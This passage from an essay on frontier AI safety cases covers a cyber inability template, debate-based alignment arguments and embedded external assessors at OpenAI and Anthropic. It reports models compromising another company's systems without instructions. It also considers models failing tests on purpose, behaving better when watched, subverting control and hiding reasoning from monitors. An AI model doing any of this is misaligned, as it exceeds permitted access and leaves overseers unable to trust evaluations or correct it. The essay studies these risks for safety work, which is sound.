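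Robinson blames OpenAI's culture rather than a missing rule, and says that rushing from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. OpenAI replies that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. If Robinson is right, a written method would not be enough, because a dissent report written the night before a launch would satisfy the guidelines but achieve very little.

### The cyber inability template

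*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak and colleagues, 2024), published by the UK's AI Security Institute, is the best-known early attempt to codify an argument for a frontier model, but it is narrower. It covers only the danger that a model could help someone carry out serious cyberattacks, and argues that the model lacks the ability to do so. The argument is set out in CAE notation and goes from the top claim through risk models, test tasks and test conditions to the results. The example in the right-hand columns is invented.

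| Step | What the author must argue | Example | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The model's cyber abilities pose no unacceptable risk | The model can't give attackers dangerous help | The claim omits a way of using the model |
| Risk models | These are the ways it could cause serious harm | An unskilled criminal uses it to shut down a hospital's network | Nobody thought of an attack by the model itself |
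| Proxy tasks | A model that could do the harm could also do these tasks | Break into a practice network with similar flaws | The practice network is harder than a real hospital's |
| Test settings | The tests bring out the model's full ability | Expert prompts, hacking tools and 100 attempts | Criminals later build better tools |
| Results | The model fails the tasks | It never gets past the first machine | It fails on purpose |

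This is more useful to a beginner than a test score alone, because each row contains an inference that someone can challenge. The proxy-task row has the same weakness as the stop-sign detector's target of 0.90. A model's failure on the proxy task is reassuring only if every model capable of the harm would pass it.

The central premise no longer holds for the strongest models. OpenAI's models compromised another company's systems without instructions to do so, which is hard to reconcile with any claim that they lack serious cyber ability. They were running with reduced safeguards at the time, but an inability claim is about what a model can do without any safeguards. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* also reported preliminary evidence that the company's then-upcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability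 in OpenAI's risk framework.

The template still suits weaker models, and perhaps other dangers that a strong model can't yet cause. A developer could also adapt it by keeping the risk models and replacing "the model fails the task" with "attackers fail the task when the model's safeguards are on". The evidence would then come from people trying to defeat the safeguards, and the safety case would need a plan for when somebody succeeds. An inability argument should likewise have specified from the start a test result at which the developer would abandon the argument.

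Developers could instead argue that a capable model can be trusted, but this is much harder. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines such an argument for a system trained through debate, a game in which AI systems argue against each other so that a judge can more easily spot a false answer. The argument requires that the system has become good at the game, that being good at it means being mostly honest, that the system won't become much less honest in use, and that the setting can tolerate some errors. The paper presents these claims as depending on open research problems. The last requirement also rules out some of the most important uses, such as having a system guard its own sandbox, where a single failure may be enough to cause serious harm.

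### Is it too early to write the method down?

Codifying any of this is arguably premature. A method begins by describing the system, and for AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by using software and other tools) nobody has settled where the system ends. The system could be the model, the model with its tools, a group of agents working together, or the whole company network they run on. A safety case for OpenAI's cybersecurity tests that covered only the sandbox would have left out Hugging Face.

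Agents that are safe alone can also be dangerous in combination. For example, one agent might be able to read customer records but not send email, while another can send email but not read the records. Neither could leak the records by itself, but together they could if they exchanged messages. A separate safety case for each agent could be sound and still miss this risk.

Another objection is that safety engineering developed around systems that fail by accident, whereas an AI model might behave better when it is being tested. If so, test results are much weaker evidence of safety, and methods borrowed from other industries may lead people to look for problems in the wrong places. Researchers agree that the method is unsettled. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, call the debate about frontier safety cases "nascent" and set out to rethink the foundations of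 such cases. Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, in *Safety Cases*, support using safety cases but list open questions about both method and implementation.

Writing the method down too early risks turning a guess into a requirement. Once a laboratory has a form with a box for the system boundary, people will fill it in and may stop asking whether the boundary makes sense. A regulator might then adopt the form, which would make it harder to change.

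Laboratories are training frontier models even though the method is unsettled, and each time somebody decides that the run is safe enough. If that person doesn't write down the reasoning, nobody else can find mistakes in it. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* argues that writing it down forces researchers to confront assumptions and rare failures they might otherwise overlook. It also gives the counterargument that people who set out to argue for safety may stop looking for evidence of danger. A dissent report partly remedies this, provided its author is free to conclude that the run should stop.

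Some evidence suggests that outsiders can improve a written argument. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the section of an Anthropic risk report on the danger of models automating research and development. It later issued an updated review that anticipated changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. METR could do this only because Anthropic had set out its argument.

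Written methods can also change quickly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, had three new versions between 29 April and 8 July 2026, each with a marked-up copy showing the changes. Frequent revision addresses the worry that a method will become fixed too soon, but a company can also revise a rule because it has become inconvenient. A written reason for each change would help readers judge it.

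The objection seems right about the arguments themselves, because nobody knows enough to standardise a proof that a frontier model is trustworthy, or to fix one definition of the system for every agent. But it seems wrong about the routine around those arguments. Without settling those questions, a laboratory can require unalterable records, a dissent report, named people with vetoes and a list of findings that would stop a run. It can write down the rest as a provisional argument with an expiry date. The boundary of the system should be one of the first claims challenged in the dissent report.

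### Assessors inside the laboratories

Few outsiders can write a useful dissent about a frontier model, and until recently those few saw mostly finished products. Apollo Research, a laboratory that studies whether models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the final version of a model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model. An outsider with access only to the public product can't check whether the company's monitors cover every use.

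Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun to let assessors work inside their companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access close to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in November with four organisations, which it names in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of what each will do.

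| Assessor | Work at OpenAI | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Looks for signs that models undermine their developers' control | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run that existing tests and monitors may have missed | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access; a test of the monitors may follow |
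| Transluce | Judges the quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; no payment |
| Goodfire | Studies the internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |

Apollo's assignment is itself close to a safety case. Apollo will examine four claims: training didn't encourage the model to subvert control, strong tests don't provoke subversion, the model hasn't attempted subversion in internal use, and any reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the same four areas.

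The claim about detectable reasoning matters more than its place at the end of the list suggests, because clean tests and a clean record in internal use would be much less reassuring if a model could hide its reasoning. Korbak and his co-authors, two of whom worked on this at OpenAI, warn in their letter that the monitorability of frontier models is declining. Detectable reasoning also protects people only if a monitor is looking for it and someone responds to the alert.

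Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its staff will see an unreleased model, its raw reasoning and safety case documentation, but can't publish results about models that OpenAI hasn't released. OpenAI can also redact confidential information from the public report, though the full version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise found the programme much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the programme falls short of that promise.

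The terms meet only some of the standards for a good contract with an outside assessor. Transluce receives no fee that could depend on its verdict, and it will publish which requests for access OpenAI refused. Apollo can say how redactions affected its conclusions, and OpenAI can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. For example, if an employee tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week, the public may learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

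It is less clear that embedding spreads expertise, because the same names recur. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR now has assignments at two of the four. Tomek Korbak worked at Anthropic, co-wrote the cyber inability template and then joined OpenAI, where he was METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. Jasmine Wang led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute before joining OpenAI. Mikita Balesni, the third signatory of the letter, was a founding member of Apollo.

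This circulation helps because people who have worked on both sides know what to ask for. But an assessor and a developer may also have learned from the same colleagues and overlook the same things. Each specialist who spends months inside one laboratory is unavailable to everyone else, including hospitals and car makers that need help with a learned component. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which may reduce conflicts of interest but don't add assessors.

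So far, the programmes appear to draw mostly on an existing small group, although nobody has published a count. They could still train new people if each team gave one place to a trainee and explained in its reports how it reached its judgements. OpenAI has to approve each member of Transluce's team, but it can screen only for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, not for inexperience.
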